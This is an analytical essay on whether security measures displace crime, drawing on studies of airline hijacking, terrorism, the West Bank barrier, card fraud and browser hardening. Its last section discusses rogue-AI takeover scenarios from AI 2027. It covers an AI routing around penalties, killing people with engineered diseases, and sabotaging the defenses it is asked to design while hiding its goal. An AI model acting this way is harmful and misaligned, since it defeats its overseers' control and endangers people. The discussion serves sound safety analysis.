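Few of these hijackers resembled members of an organized terrorist group. In 1969, 96% of them wanted to go to Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution. By 1972 only 25% did, after word had spread about how Cuba treated hijackers. In late 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted out, and nobody has found him. Seventeen others tried to copy him, but the authorities caught or killed every one. A change to the planes' rear doors then made such jumps much more dangerous.

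Security tightened in steps. A task force that the Federal Aviation Administration set up in 1969 combined a metal detector with a behavioral profile of likely hijackers, which included such signs as buying a one-way ticket with cash (Reighard and Dailey, 1978, *Task force deterrence of air piracy*). From 1970 the major airlines checked passengers who fitted the profile for weapons, and armed air marshals rode on some flights. On January 5, 1973, airlines had to begin searching all passengers and their carry-on bags. Between then and September 1976 there were only 11 hijackings, and the authorities caught all the hijackers.

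Landes tested whether hijacking was a fad that would have faded anyway, using the number of hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. According to his model, if foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972 had been half as common, there would have been 15 to 19% fewer American ones. If the United States had caught 80% of its hijackers in those years instead of 45%, there would have been 55 to 63% fewer. The risk of capture in the United States had no clear effect on hijackings elsewhere. That is what one would expect if it mainly deterred people who planned to hijack American planes.

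Landes estimates that without screening, and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by September 1976. (His conclusion gives 67 as the upper figure, but his cost estimates use 60.) That would have meant 14 to 19 a year in total, compared with 25 a year before 1973 and three a year afterward. On his figures, then, a quarter to a half of the fall had some other cause. The two most common types of hijacking, to reach Cuba and to collect a ransom, were already declining.

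Screening cost a net $194 million over the period, in 1974 dollars. Landes puts this at between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting passengers' time. The upper figure assumes that a treaty with Cuba, signed in February 1973, caused all of the increase in the risk of capture. But if hijackers turned to other kinds of attack, these figures are a poor measure of what it cost to prevent an attack of any kind.

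### More kidnappings and assassinations

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for this kind of displacement in quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks (those involving more than one country) from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell. But assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside hostage, rose. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, describes a one-for-one switch from hijacking to other complex attacks such as kidnapping, with no change in the total number of incidents.

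A rise in kidnappings after 1973 could be a coincidence, so Enders and Sandler tested for a link to metal detectors using a vector autoregression, a set of linked equations with one for each type of attack. Each equation predicts the quarterly number of attacks of one type from the recent numbers of all types. The model also includes a variable for each policy, set to 0 before the policy begins and 1 afterward. The variable's coefficient estimates any lasting change that the earlier pattern of attacks doesn't explain.

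Suppose kidnappings had been rising by one a quarter, reached 10 at the end of 1972, and then jumped to 14 in the next quarter. The model would predict 11 from the trend and attribute only the other three to whatever changed in early 1973, whereas a simple comparison of the two quarters would attribute all four extra kidnappings to the metal detectors. The links between the equations help to show which types of attack replace each other. If kidnappings tend to exceed the predicted number when hijackings drop, the two are probably substitutes. Types that rise and fall together are complements, perhaps because groups use both in the same campaign. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of both substitutes and complements.

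The model shows when a change happened, but not what caused it. If some other event in early 1973 made kidnapping more attractive, its effect would be included in the estimate for the detectors. Van Ours and Vollaard could compare car models that got immobilizers in different years, but American airports all had to begin full screening on the same day. The model also uses counts of attacks, not records of individual attackers, so it can't show that anyone who would have hijacked a plane kidnapped somebody instead.

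This last problem is serious because so many early hijackers were fugitives and extortionists. A hijacker who wanted to get to Havana was unlikely to turn to assassination when he could no longer bring a gun on board. For displacement to explain the rise in other terrorism, screening must have blocked hijackings by terrorists. The evidence on this is mixed, and some suggests that the period's security measures significantly reduced only hijackings unrelated to terrorism.

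Enders and Sandler also found that after American embassies were fortified, there were fewer barricade missions in the long run but more assassinations. A stronger wall makes an embassy harder to seize, but diplomats still have to leave the building. Someone who would have taken embassy staff hostage may instead shoot one of them on the way to work. If this happened, the displacement was malign in Barr and Pease's sense, because many hostages survive.

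### Five studies of much the same attacks

By 2006 there was still very little other evidence. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism measure with even a moderately strong design. Five of the seven dealt with airport security.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime research, gives the pooled results of those five. Tighter airport security led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more events of other kinds. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in the total was not. These results are consistent with complete displacement, although a moderate rise or fall in the total could also have gone undetected.

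Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988. They largely analyzed the same attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the five had been separate experiments. None of them covers the security that airports introduced after 2001.

Lum and colleagues conclude that fortifying embassies and otherwise protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks. This may be compatible with Enders and Sandler's seemingly more favorable finding, because fortification could have reduced barricade missions, which it was best suited to stop, without reducing attacks on diplomats overall.

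More evaluations have been done since then, but mostly of other measures. According to *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (2024), a later search of nearly 70,000 records found 67 eligible studies, more than 50 of them about policing. *Situational Crime Prevention Measures to Prevent Terrorist Attacks Against Soft Targets* (Marchment, Clemmow and Gill, 2025) sets out a plan to map the evidence on protecting crowded places and other targets with little security. The map is meant to include evidence on why such measures work, which is rarely clear from attack counts alone.

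### What a count of attacks leaves out

Even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, screening could have done a lot of good or harm. For example, if an average hijacking took 80 people hostage and half of all hijackings killed one person, the 6.25 hijackings that screening prevented would have meant 500 hostages and about three deaths. If half of the 6.8 new attacks were kidnappings of one person and half were assassinations that killed one person, they would have meant three or four hostages and three or four deaths. The number of attacks and deaths would have hardly changed, but almost 500 fewer people would have been taken hostage.

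These numbers are invented, but real attacks differ in the same ways. A planeload of hostages usually puts more pressure on a government than a single hostage does, so a group that has to switch to kidnapping may win fewer concessions. But everyone knows where a hijacked plane is, whereas kidnappers can hide, so the group might also lose fewer members.

Screening can also weaken hijackers who get past it. Landes points out that a hijacker who claims to have a bomb is less believable if he has just walked through a metal detector. London's post office robbers had a similar problem when they tried to bluff staff behind a security screen.

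Averages also obscure the rare attack that is far worse than the rest. Gaibulloev and Sandler's *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* reports that the four hijackings of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people, as many as all transnational terrorism from 1988 through 2000. If screening had earlier prevented even one attack like that, it would have been worth far more than the figures for 1968 to 1988 suggest. But the 2001 hijackers found a way past the screening. The system had been in use for 28 years, so attackers had plenty of time to study it.

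### Groups that had already attacked aviation

Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016), in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, repeat several objections to Enders and Sandler's work that two of them, Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, made ten years earlier. They argue that different attacks need different skills and serve different purposes. Hijackers in the 1970s mostly wanted concessions from a government, while someone who puts a bomb on a plane wants to kill the passengers. Perry and colleagues report no evidence that bombings of airliners replaced hijackings. The difference in purpose is a good argument against displacement to bombs, but it makes displacement to kidnapping more plausible, because kidnappers also take hostages to bargain.

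Clarke and Newman also object that Enders and Sandler treat terrorists around the world as if they were closely connected. A fall in hijackings by one group and a rise in kidnappings by another may be unrelated. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, avoided this problem by using the Global Terrorism Database to study only groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found both displacement and diffusion of benefits, depending on which other methods, targets and weapons they looked at.

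This is better evidence about substitution than worldwide totals, because these groups were the most likely to feel the effect of the detectors. It suggests that some attackers switched, but that the detectors also reduced some other attacks. However, the database starts in 1970, so the comparison includes only three years of attacks from before full screening.

### Attacks on Americans after September 2001

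After September 2001 the United States greatly increased security at home, and many people expected terrorists to attack Americans abroad instead. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested this using data on attacks against American targets from 1994 to 2013. They found that attacks fell both inside the United States and abroad. Both they and Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, so the choice of model alone doesn't explain why only Enders and Sandler found displacement.

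They suggest that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with conflicts at home, and that only a handful have ever attacked in another country. Better security in the United States hardly affected the rest, since a group that wasn't planning to attack there had no reason to change its plans.

But if security at home made little difference to most foreign groups, it can't easily explain why they attacked fewer Americans abroad. The United States also launched its War on Terror in October 2001. The model tests for a change after September 2001, so it can't separate the effect of better security from that of the military campaign or anything else that began around then. The study is decent evidence that attacks didn't simply move abroad, but weaker evidence that better security caused the fall.

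### The West Bank barrier

A barrier built in stages allows a better test, because researchers can see whether attackers move to the parts that are still open. Israel began to build one along and inside the West Bank in mid-2002, during the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. Its stated purpose was to keep attackers, especially suicide bombers, out of Israel. Most of it is a fence with sensors, ditches and patrol roads, and about 40 km is concrete wall. People can cross at checkpoints. Nearly 500 of the planned 560 km were in operation by the end of 2009.

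Perry and colleagues analyzed 17,706 attacks on Israelis from 1999 to 2011, using records from the Israel Security Agency. Suicide bombings on the Israeli side had almost stopped by early 2005, when the barrier was only half finished. From 2002 to 2006 these bombings made up less than 5% of attacks in Israel but caused more than half of the deaths.

The table shows the estimated changes on the Israeli side, measured in standard deviations of the quarterly counts before construction. Researchers usually call a change of 0.8 standard deviations large.

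| What changed | When construction began | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, all segments | −1.00 | +0.13 |
| Attacks, without the Jerusalem segment | −1.33 | −1.91 |
| Attacks, Jerusalem segment only | +0.13 | +3.17 |
| Deaths, all segments | −1.90 | −6.54 |
| Deaths, Jerusalem segment only | +2.11 | +0.61 |

The segment around Jerusalem, which Perry and colleagues treat as an exception, accounted for about two thirds of all attacks on the Israeli side before construction. The barrier had gaps there, and some 250,000 Palestinians in and around Jerusalem could move freely between the city, Israel and the West Bank. Shootings declined, while stabbings and attacks with Molotov cocktails became more common. Attackers could get a knife or a bottle of gasoline in the city, but they would have had to carry a gun through a checkpoint.

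The researchers call this adaptation rather than displacement because they think the new attackers were probably not the people who had organized suicide bombings. This is a guess, since they didn't identify the attackers. Either way, the new methods were generally less deadly than a suicide bombing.

The long-run estimate of about 185 fewer deaths a quarter is too large to take literally, since the average before construction was 17. It could be right only if deaths would otherwise have risen to more than ten times that average. The yearly count of suicide bombings is more convincing than the model.

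Perry and colleagues found little sign that attackers moved to unfinished segments. Attacks did not increase at the southern end, where Israel had built nothing, but that area had averaged fewer than three attacks a quarter even before construction. Tests of other neighboring segments gave the same result. Attacks on Israelis inside the West Bank fell about as much as attacks in Israel, even though attackers could reach settlements there without crossing the barrier.

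### Other explanations for the fall in attacks

The barrier alone can't easily explain this drop on both sides, because a fence can't stop someone from attacking a target on his own side of it. The drop suggests that something else was reducing attacks on both sides. The most obvious candidate is the Israeli army's offensive at the end of March 2002, when soldiers moved into most of the West Bank's cities and arrested thousands of people. The model dates the start of construction to the next quarter. Attacks began to fall before any part of the barrier was working. Perry and colleagues interpret this as an anticipatory benefit, but the offensive would explain it just as well.

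Attacks had also risen to an unusually high peak by early 2002. Governments are most likely to start building a barrier at such a peak, and attacks often decline afterward with or without a barrier.

Perry and colleagues consider other explanations for the fall in attacks that began in 2002. They reject increased policing because the police force grew more slowly than the population between 2000 and 2009, but this comparison leaves out the army. A ceasefire agreement in February 2005 came too late to explain the start of the fall, though it may have helped keep attacks low. The researchers found no sign that Palestinian groups had lost money or outside support. The security agency also let them see its classified threat records, which showed no decrease in warnings of specific, immediate attacks. This suggests that the groups still wanted to attack, but outsiders can't check the records.

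They see the army's raids as part of how the barrier worked rather than as a rival explanation. To get around the barrier, organizers had to involve more people and communicate more, which gave the security agency more chances to discover a plot. Suppose each person in a plot has a 10% chance of giving it away. The chance of discovery is then about 27% with three people (1 − 0.9³) and about 47% with six. So a defense can help stop an attack even when the attackers know a way around it.

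Amjad Abidi, a leader of the militant group Islamic Jihad in the city of Jenin, told interrogators that the barrier had forced him and a colleague to change their targets, and that if Israel had finished it, they would have had to think of other ways to attack. His account describes displacement in a place where the statistics show almost none. It needs some caution, because he was a prisoner and the security agency published it.

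## Chip payment cards, hardened browsers and the routes left open

Organizers had to find new people, targets or weapons to get around the West Bank barrier. Switching is much easier for a criminal with a stolen card number, because a number that no longer works in a shop may still work on a website. A hacker who can't break into a company through an employee's web browser can try the company's firewall from the same desk. If displacement is ever close to complete, it should be in cases like these.

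### How a chip defeats copying

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every payment. A criminal who runs the card through a cheap reader can write those data onto a blank card, which a shop's terminal can't distinguish from the original. A chip instead holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each payment. The issuing bank can check the code, but a criminal who records it gains little, because the next payment needs a different one.

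Britain introduced the chip together with a rule that customers type a PIN in shops instead of signing. Murdoch (2010), in *Chip & PIN 5 years on*, points out that people often confuse the effects of the two. The chip protects against copied cards by showing that the card is genuine, while the PIN protects against cards stolen from customers or the mail by showing that the right person is holding the card.

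Neither the chip nor the PIN helps when a customer buys something online or by phone. There is no terminal to read the chip, so the shop asks for the card number and other printed details, which are the same for every purchase. Card readers that plug into a home computer would solve this, but *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) reports that few merchants or cardholders adopted them.

### British card fraud after 2004

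British banks began the switch in October 2003, and by August 2006 customers were using a PIN for 99.8% of chip payments. The table shows losses on British cards in millions of pounds, based on industry figures from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
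|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| Cards taken from the mail | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |

Chip and PIN targeted fraud with counterfeit cards, lost or stolen cards, and cards taken from the mail. From 2004 to 2006, these three types of fraud fell by £135 million while remote fraud rose by £62 million, or 46% of the fall. From 2004 to 2008, the rise was more than twice the fall (£178 million against £83 million), but from 2004 to 2010 it was only 35% of the fall. The apparent amount of displacement therefore depends heavily on the end year.

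These percentages also count the growth of online shopping as displacement. Home of Direct Commerce reports that remote fraud fell from 0.7% of sales in 2004 to 0.5% in 2006. Together with the losses in the table, those rates imply that remote sales roughly doubled, from about £22 billion to £43 billion. At the 2004 rate, sales of £43 billion would have led to about £300 million of fraud, but the actual figure was £213 million. So the growth in sales can explain the whole increase in fraud without any displacement. MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* shows the same pattern over a longer period. Remote fraud rose by 243% from 2001 to 2008, while online sales rose by 524%.

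But this assumes that the fraud rate would otherwise have stayed the same. If shops were getting better at spotting fraud, the rate might have fallen even faster without displacement. Another approach is to extend the earlier trend in losses. Remote fraud was growing quickly before chip and PIN. Levi and Handley (2002) put losses in 2000 at 142 times their 1991 level, which was very low. MPA's figures imply losses of about £96 million in 2001, so remote fraud grew by about 16% a year until 2004. At that pace, losses would have reached about £277 million in 2008, £52 million less than the actual figure. This excess is about three fifths of the fall in the three types of fraud that chip and PIN targeted. The largest yearly jump in remote fraud, 37%, came in 2007, just after PINs became compulsory.

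The two methods give such different answers that the British totals can't show how much fraud moved online. Murdoch, who puts the cost of the British switch at £1–2 billion, likewise says that nobody can be sure whether fraud would have risen more without it. He adds that violent crime probably fell because a stolen card was worth less to a robber.

### The stripe that stayed on the card

The evidence that counterfeiting moved abroad is clearer. Chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, because many terminals in other countries couldn't read chips. Criminals tampered with terminals in British shops to record the card data and the PIN, then made copies of the cards and withdrew cash abroad. The new system had helped them in one way, because customers now typed their PINs in shops as well as at cash machines.

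According to American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud*, counterfeit fraud in British shops fell from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million, apparently in 2007. Total counterfeit losses on British cards rose from £129.7 million to £144.3 million over the same period. Losses outside British shops, presumably mostly abroad, therefore rose from £24 million to £113 million. This increase of £89 million more than offset the £75 million fall in British shops.

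This displacement didn't last, because other countries introduced chips too. Fraud abroad on British cards fell from £230 million in 2008 to £94 million in 2010. By then the five countries with the most such fraud were all outside Europe, and the share in the United States, which still relied on magnetic stripes, had grown from 14% in 2005 to 23%. As with immobilizers, the benefit depended on coverage. An evaluation in 2008 would have found more counterfeit fraud than before the chip, but that fraud fell by more than half over the next two years.

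Australia had a similar delay within its own borders. King (2019) explains in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* that Australian cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips, two or three years longer than shops. Counterfeiters kept using the cash machines, and their takings did not fall sharply until 2017.

### The American switch in October 2015

In October 2015, American card networks began to charge shops without chip terminals for counterfeit fraud that the terminals would have prevented. Slides from the Federal Reserve (2018) show that in-person fraud fell from $12.17 per $10,000 spent in 2015 to $9.34 in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $15.45 to $18.71. Because these rates are relative to spending, the growth of online shopping can't explain the rise in remote fraud as it could in Britain.

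According to King's 2019 paper, card fraud totaled $7.5 billion in 2016, of which nearly $4.6 billion was remote and the other $2.9 billion or so was in person. Dividing each amount by its fraud rate gives spending of about $2.5 trillion remotely and $3.1 trillion in person. At those spending levels, the lower in-person rate meant about $0.88 billion less fraud than at the 2015 rate, while the higher remote rate meant about $0.80 billion more, offsetting about nine tenths of the fall.

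That would be nearly complete displacement if the chip caused both changes. But the share of in-person payments using a chip rose only from 2% to 19% that year, according to Fox Business' *Fed Study Finds Continued Growth in Credit-Card Payments*. In-person fraud fell by 23%, so chips would have had to prevent more fraud than their share of payments would suggest. That is possible if the shops counterfeiters preferred were the first to upgrade. Otherwise something else reduced in-person fraud, and something other than the chip may have increased remote fraud too.

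As of early 2025, nobody had estimated these two American rates for any year after 2016, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025). The paper tracks debit card fraud through 2021 instead. On networks that usually ask for a PIN, counterfeit fraud fell from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard traditionally relied on signatures and stopped requiring them in 2018. On those networks, counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. The rate in France and Australia was about 10 cents.

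One likely reason is that criminals make counterfeit cards with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may read the magnetic stripe instead. In the guarded building example, moving guards away from a closed entrance was safe only if intruders couldn't reopen it, but criminals can reopen the magnetic stripe route by damaging the chip.

Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled on the networks without PINs, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. In Britain such losses fell by more than half between 2004 and 2008. The contrast supports Murdoch's distinction, since American chip cards often didn't require a PIN.

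### Checking online payments one by one

Remote purchases accounted for 71% of British card losses in 2025, up from 30% in 2004. Total card fraud in 2025 was almost as high as in 2008, but people were spending far more by card. Fraud losses were 14p per £100 spent in 2004, 12p in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025. This fall was not due to chips alone, because banks also got better at preventing fraud in remote purchases, which chips don't protect.

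Banks can monitor online payments fairly easily. Before chip and PIN, many British shops accepted cards without contacting the bank at the time of sale. An online shop normally asks the bank before sending the goods, so the bank's software can compare the purchase with the customer's habits and refuse it or ask for more proof. From 2008 to 2010, as more shops asked online customers for a password that the bank checked, remote fraud fell by 31%. The industry credits these passwords, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. In France, fraud on domestic remote purchases was about €26 per €10,000 in 2009. By 2017, it was about €6 on those where the bank separately checked the customer's identity.

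UK Finance estimates that banks stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025. That was 69% of the total attempted, up from 61% in 2016, but the share depends on how banks count repeated attempts with the same card.

Criminals have adapted by tricking customers into giving away the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm a purchase. With a passcode, a criminal can add the victim's card to a digital wallet on his own phone. But the average loss per remote fraud case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Criminals had to commit more than twice as many frauds to steal about the same amount.

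Fraud is harder to catch when the customer makes the payment. Losses to scams that persuade people to transfer money rose by 19% in 2025 to £576 million, nearly as much as all card fraud. Victims of investment scams often believe in the investment and ignore the bank's warnings, and the first payments may be too small to look unusual. Some of these scammers might otherwise have stolen card numbers, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how many.

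### How browsers and phones became costlier to break into

Many of the most serious software flaws are memory errors. A program written in an older language such as C or C++ may write data beyond the space it has reserved, or keep using memory it has already given up. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes make the program run their own code.

Browser makers limit the damage with a sandbox, which runs the code that handles web pages with very few privileges. An attacker who takes over that code can't read the user's files without a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and may need a third to control the whole device. Attacks that start on a web page have to get through the sandbox to reach the rest of the device, so strengthening it makes all of them harder.

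Google has gone further with Android, its phone operating system, by writing much of the new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust. This helped even without rewriting all the old code, because new code tends to have the most undiscovered flaws. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. According to Google, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's known security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

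Attackers can still look for weaker code on the same device. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes several attacks from 2025 that escaped a browser's sandbox. They all went through the operating system or the software that runs the graphics chip, which often comes from another company, and none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

Another attack used a Samsung program that scans the pictures on a phone. The attacker sent a picture over WhatsApp, and if the user downloaded it, the Samsung program opened it automatically. The program had no sandbox of its own and read pictures with C++ code, so a single memory error gave the attacker access to every photo and video in the phone's shared storage. The attacker could steal them without the further steps needed to take over the rest of the phone.

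### Did attackers move to network devices?

Charrier and colleagues compile Google's yearly count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available. They counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Products used mainly by businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 (48%), their highest share so far. About half of those 43 were in security and networking products, such as firewalls and the devices that let employees connect from home.

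This looks like displacement from browsers to network devices, but the business share rose only two percentage points, from 46% in 2024 to 48%. Zero-days also rose in consumer products, from 42 to 47, and in operating systems, from 31 to 39. Some attackers may have moved from browsers to the operating systems underneath them rather than to firewalls.

The attackers also want different things. Just over half of the zero-days that Google linked to governments' own spies were in network and security devices. Commercial spyware companies still target phones and browsers. A customer who wants one person's messages usually can't get them from a company's firewall, so better phone security is more likely to raise the price of an attack than to send the customer elsewhere.

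Better security can even raise the count of zero-days. Phone zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in 2025, partly because several attacks had to chain three or more flaws together. An attack that once needed one flaw and now needs three adds three to the count instead of one, although it has become harder to carry out.

An attacker who wants a company's files can get in through a network device, such as a firewall, instead of a browser, and the device may be much easier to break into. Many of these devices had basic flaws, such as running what a visitor typed into a web form as a command without checking it first. If the firewall was already the easiest way in, further work on the browser did not protect the company against this attacker.

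### What the counts miss

Google can count only the zero-days that somebody has detected and disclosed. Suppose attackers exploit 40 flaws in network devices every year. If investigators find 20% of them one year and 35% the next, the count rises from 8 to 14. Some of the apparent shift toward network devices could therefore come from investigators looking there more often.

The error could also go the other way. Google found 14 zero-days in 2025 in edge devices, which sit between a company's network and the internet, but Charrier and colleagues think the true number is probably higher. If investigators found only a fifth, there were 70. Attackers have also become better at hiding browser attacks, so part of the fall in browser zero-days may be due to attacks going undetected. The counts are consistent with browser hardening pushing attackers elsewhere, but they are too incomplete to show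 how many attackers moved.

Network devices are harder to monitor than the computers behind them. A company can install software on its office computers that records which programs run and raises an alarm when one behaves strangely. Most routers and firewalls don't have such software, so an intruder can remain there for a long time and leave little evidence for investigators. A company that monitors only its office computers is therefore not watching a route that is still open to attackers. With payment cards, by contrast, much of the fraud moved to purchases that banks could check one by one.

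Attackers who stay hidden can also make later attacks easier. Charrier and colleagues describe a campaign linked to Chinese spies that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. With a product's source code, the spies could look for new flaws in the product and use them against the company's customers.

A company can still watch what happens after the break-in. An intruder who controls the firewall usually wants files on a server and has to cross the internal network to reach them. Charrier and colleagues recommend separating firewalls and similar devices from the most important systems and looking for unusual database requests and commands. This can catch intruders who came in by different routes, including routes the company didn't know about. It helps less if the firewall holds what the intruder came for, such as employees' passwords.

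## Whether defenses would stop a rogue AI or only redirect it

Most of the attackers in the earlier cases had some limitation that made a defense worth having even if they avoided it. Joyriders lost interest, many burglars knew only a few ways to steal, and the organizers of suicide bombings needed more helpers. A capable rogue AI might have no such limitation. It might pursue the same goal for as long as it ran, know more methods than any human specialist, and compare thousands of plans before trying one. If a single success gave it lasting control, people would have to block every route it could find, including routes they had never thought of.

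Unlike a burglar, a rogue AI might also help design the defenses against it. People facing a dangerous AI would probably turn to their most capable AIs for help. If those were the AIs that had gone wrong, the defenses could fail exactly where they were needed.

### From penalties to defenses

Arbital's entry on the nearest unblocked strategy describes a mistake in designing an AI, not an attack on a defended target. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It tells jokes and takes out the garbage until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalize that, so the AI plans to use cocaine. They penalize every banned drug, and it looks for a new one. They penalize drugging people without their consent, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. Each penalty rules out the plan the programmers noticed but leaves the goal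 that made the plan attractive.

Arbital gives three conditions under which an AI blocked from one plan is likely to turn to a similar one. First, the AI must choose actions by their consequences, so that its reasons for choosing one plan also favor similar ones. Second, there must be too many similar plans for anybody to list. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the center square can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but nobody can check every possible drug. Third, the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they value, whereas a chess programmer can define checkmate and so doesn't have to keep patching the program.

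A penalty relies on a description of what the AI must not do, so the AI can avoid the penalty with any plan that the description fails to cover. A physical defense acts on whatever reaches it, so an air filter can trap a virus that nobody has named. The third condition is also much less important here, because people can know they don't want an AI to seize control without having a complete account of human values.

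The other two conditions still hold for an AI that plans ahead in a complicated world, so an AI blocked on one route will probably find another, though not necessarily one that is nearly as good. Arbital's AI loses almost nothing by switching from heroin to cocaine, whereas a burglar who finds the door reinforced may be left with only a window that is much harder to get through. The argument about penalties doesn't show how much worse the next-best route would be. That route also needn't resemble the blocked one. An AI that chose routes by their chance of success could switch from engineering a disease to hacking.

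One reply under the entry argues that sensible developers would never build an AI by giving it a goal and then patching out the bad results, because the approach looks hopeless. If so, the original problem may not arise, but an AI could still acquire a bad goal in some other way, and people would then have to rely on defenses.

### Buterin's case for defense

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. In its worse ending, a company called OpenBrain builds AIs far more capable than any human and wrongly believes they share its aims. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases.

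Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people can cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that defenders would use these advances too.

He would defend against disease by combining cleaner indoor air, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate quarantine threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these guesses imply an 18-fold reduction (4 × 3 × 1.5), near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles from spreading.

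That is true only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 lowers this to one or fewer, so outbreaks stop growing, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, so they still grow. The threefold gain from quarantine also requires a test that recognizes the disease. If the test misses a new disease, the total reduction is only sixfold.

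Buterin expects software developers to eventually have the advantage over hackers, because they can use AI to find the flaws in their code before they release it. He concedes that in the short term an attacker with exclusive access to such an AI would find many flaws. To protect people from persuasion, he would give them AI assistants that run on their own devices and work only for them. If there isn't time to equip everyone, he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

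He thinks a war with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous even with these defenses. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

His argument rests on three conditions. Consensus-1 must not control all the local authorities that run physical security. It must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves. If each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In practice they are probably linked, since an AI that controlled the news could also persuade governments to buy its security systems. That makes it more likely that the three conditions all hold or all fail.

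### Better plans and sabotaged defenses

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Vitalik Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and commented on it point by point. The essay goes through disease, hacking and persuasion as means of attack and argues that none is certain to work. Another reader, Abram Demski, replied that this can't make people safe, because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would probably have a better way to kill them than any they could list.

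Demski's objection is hard to answer, but it applies equally to good and bad defenses, so it doesn't help us judge how much any of them is worth. A method nobody has thought of still has to work through something, such as computers, machines, microbes or human helpers. The objection makes it likely that better plans exist, but not that all of them avoid every defended step.

Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular strategy by preparing carefully. He also expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he doesn't think surviving the first strike would be enough. Even if France's power grid could withstand hacking, France would still face an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories.

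Demski's other objection is that people would rely on the best AIs for new technology, including defenses, and in *AI 2027* those AIs are all on the same side. If a particular defense would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski doubts that having hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

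Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks sabotage would be risky for the AI. Suppose OpenBrain's staff ask it for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI left out, the omission is evidence that the AI is holding back. The staff could then train it to stop, and might remove its hidden goal in the process.

Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would draw that conclusion. He points out that OpenAI hasn't adopted many reforms that outside experts might recommend to keep it from gaining too much power, yet the public doesn't treat this as proof of bad intent. An AI could likewise run plenty of impressive defense projects and leave out only those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's whole staff has far more power over its AIs than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for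 a company where everyone distrusts the AI, but he expects that the leaders would trust it and only a few lower-level employees would be suspicious.

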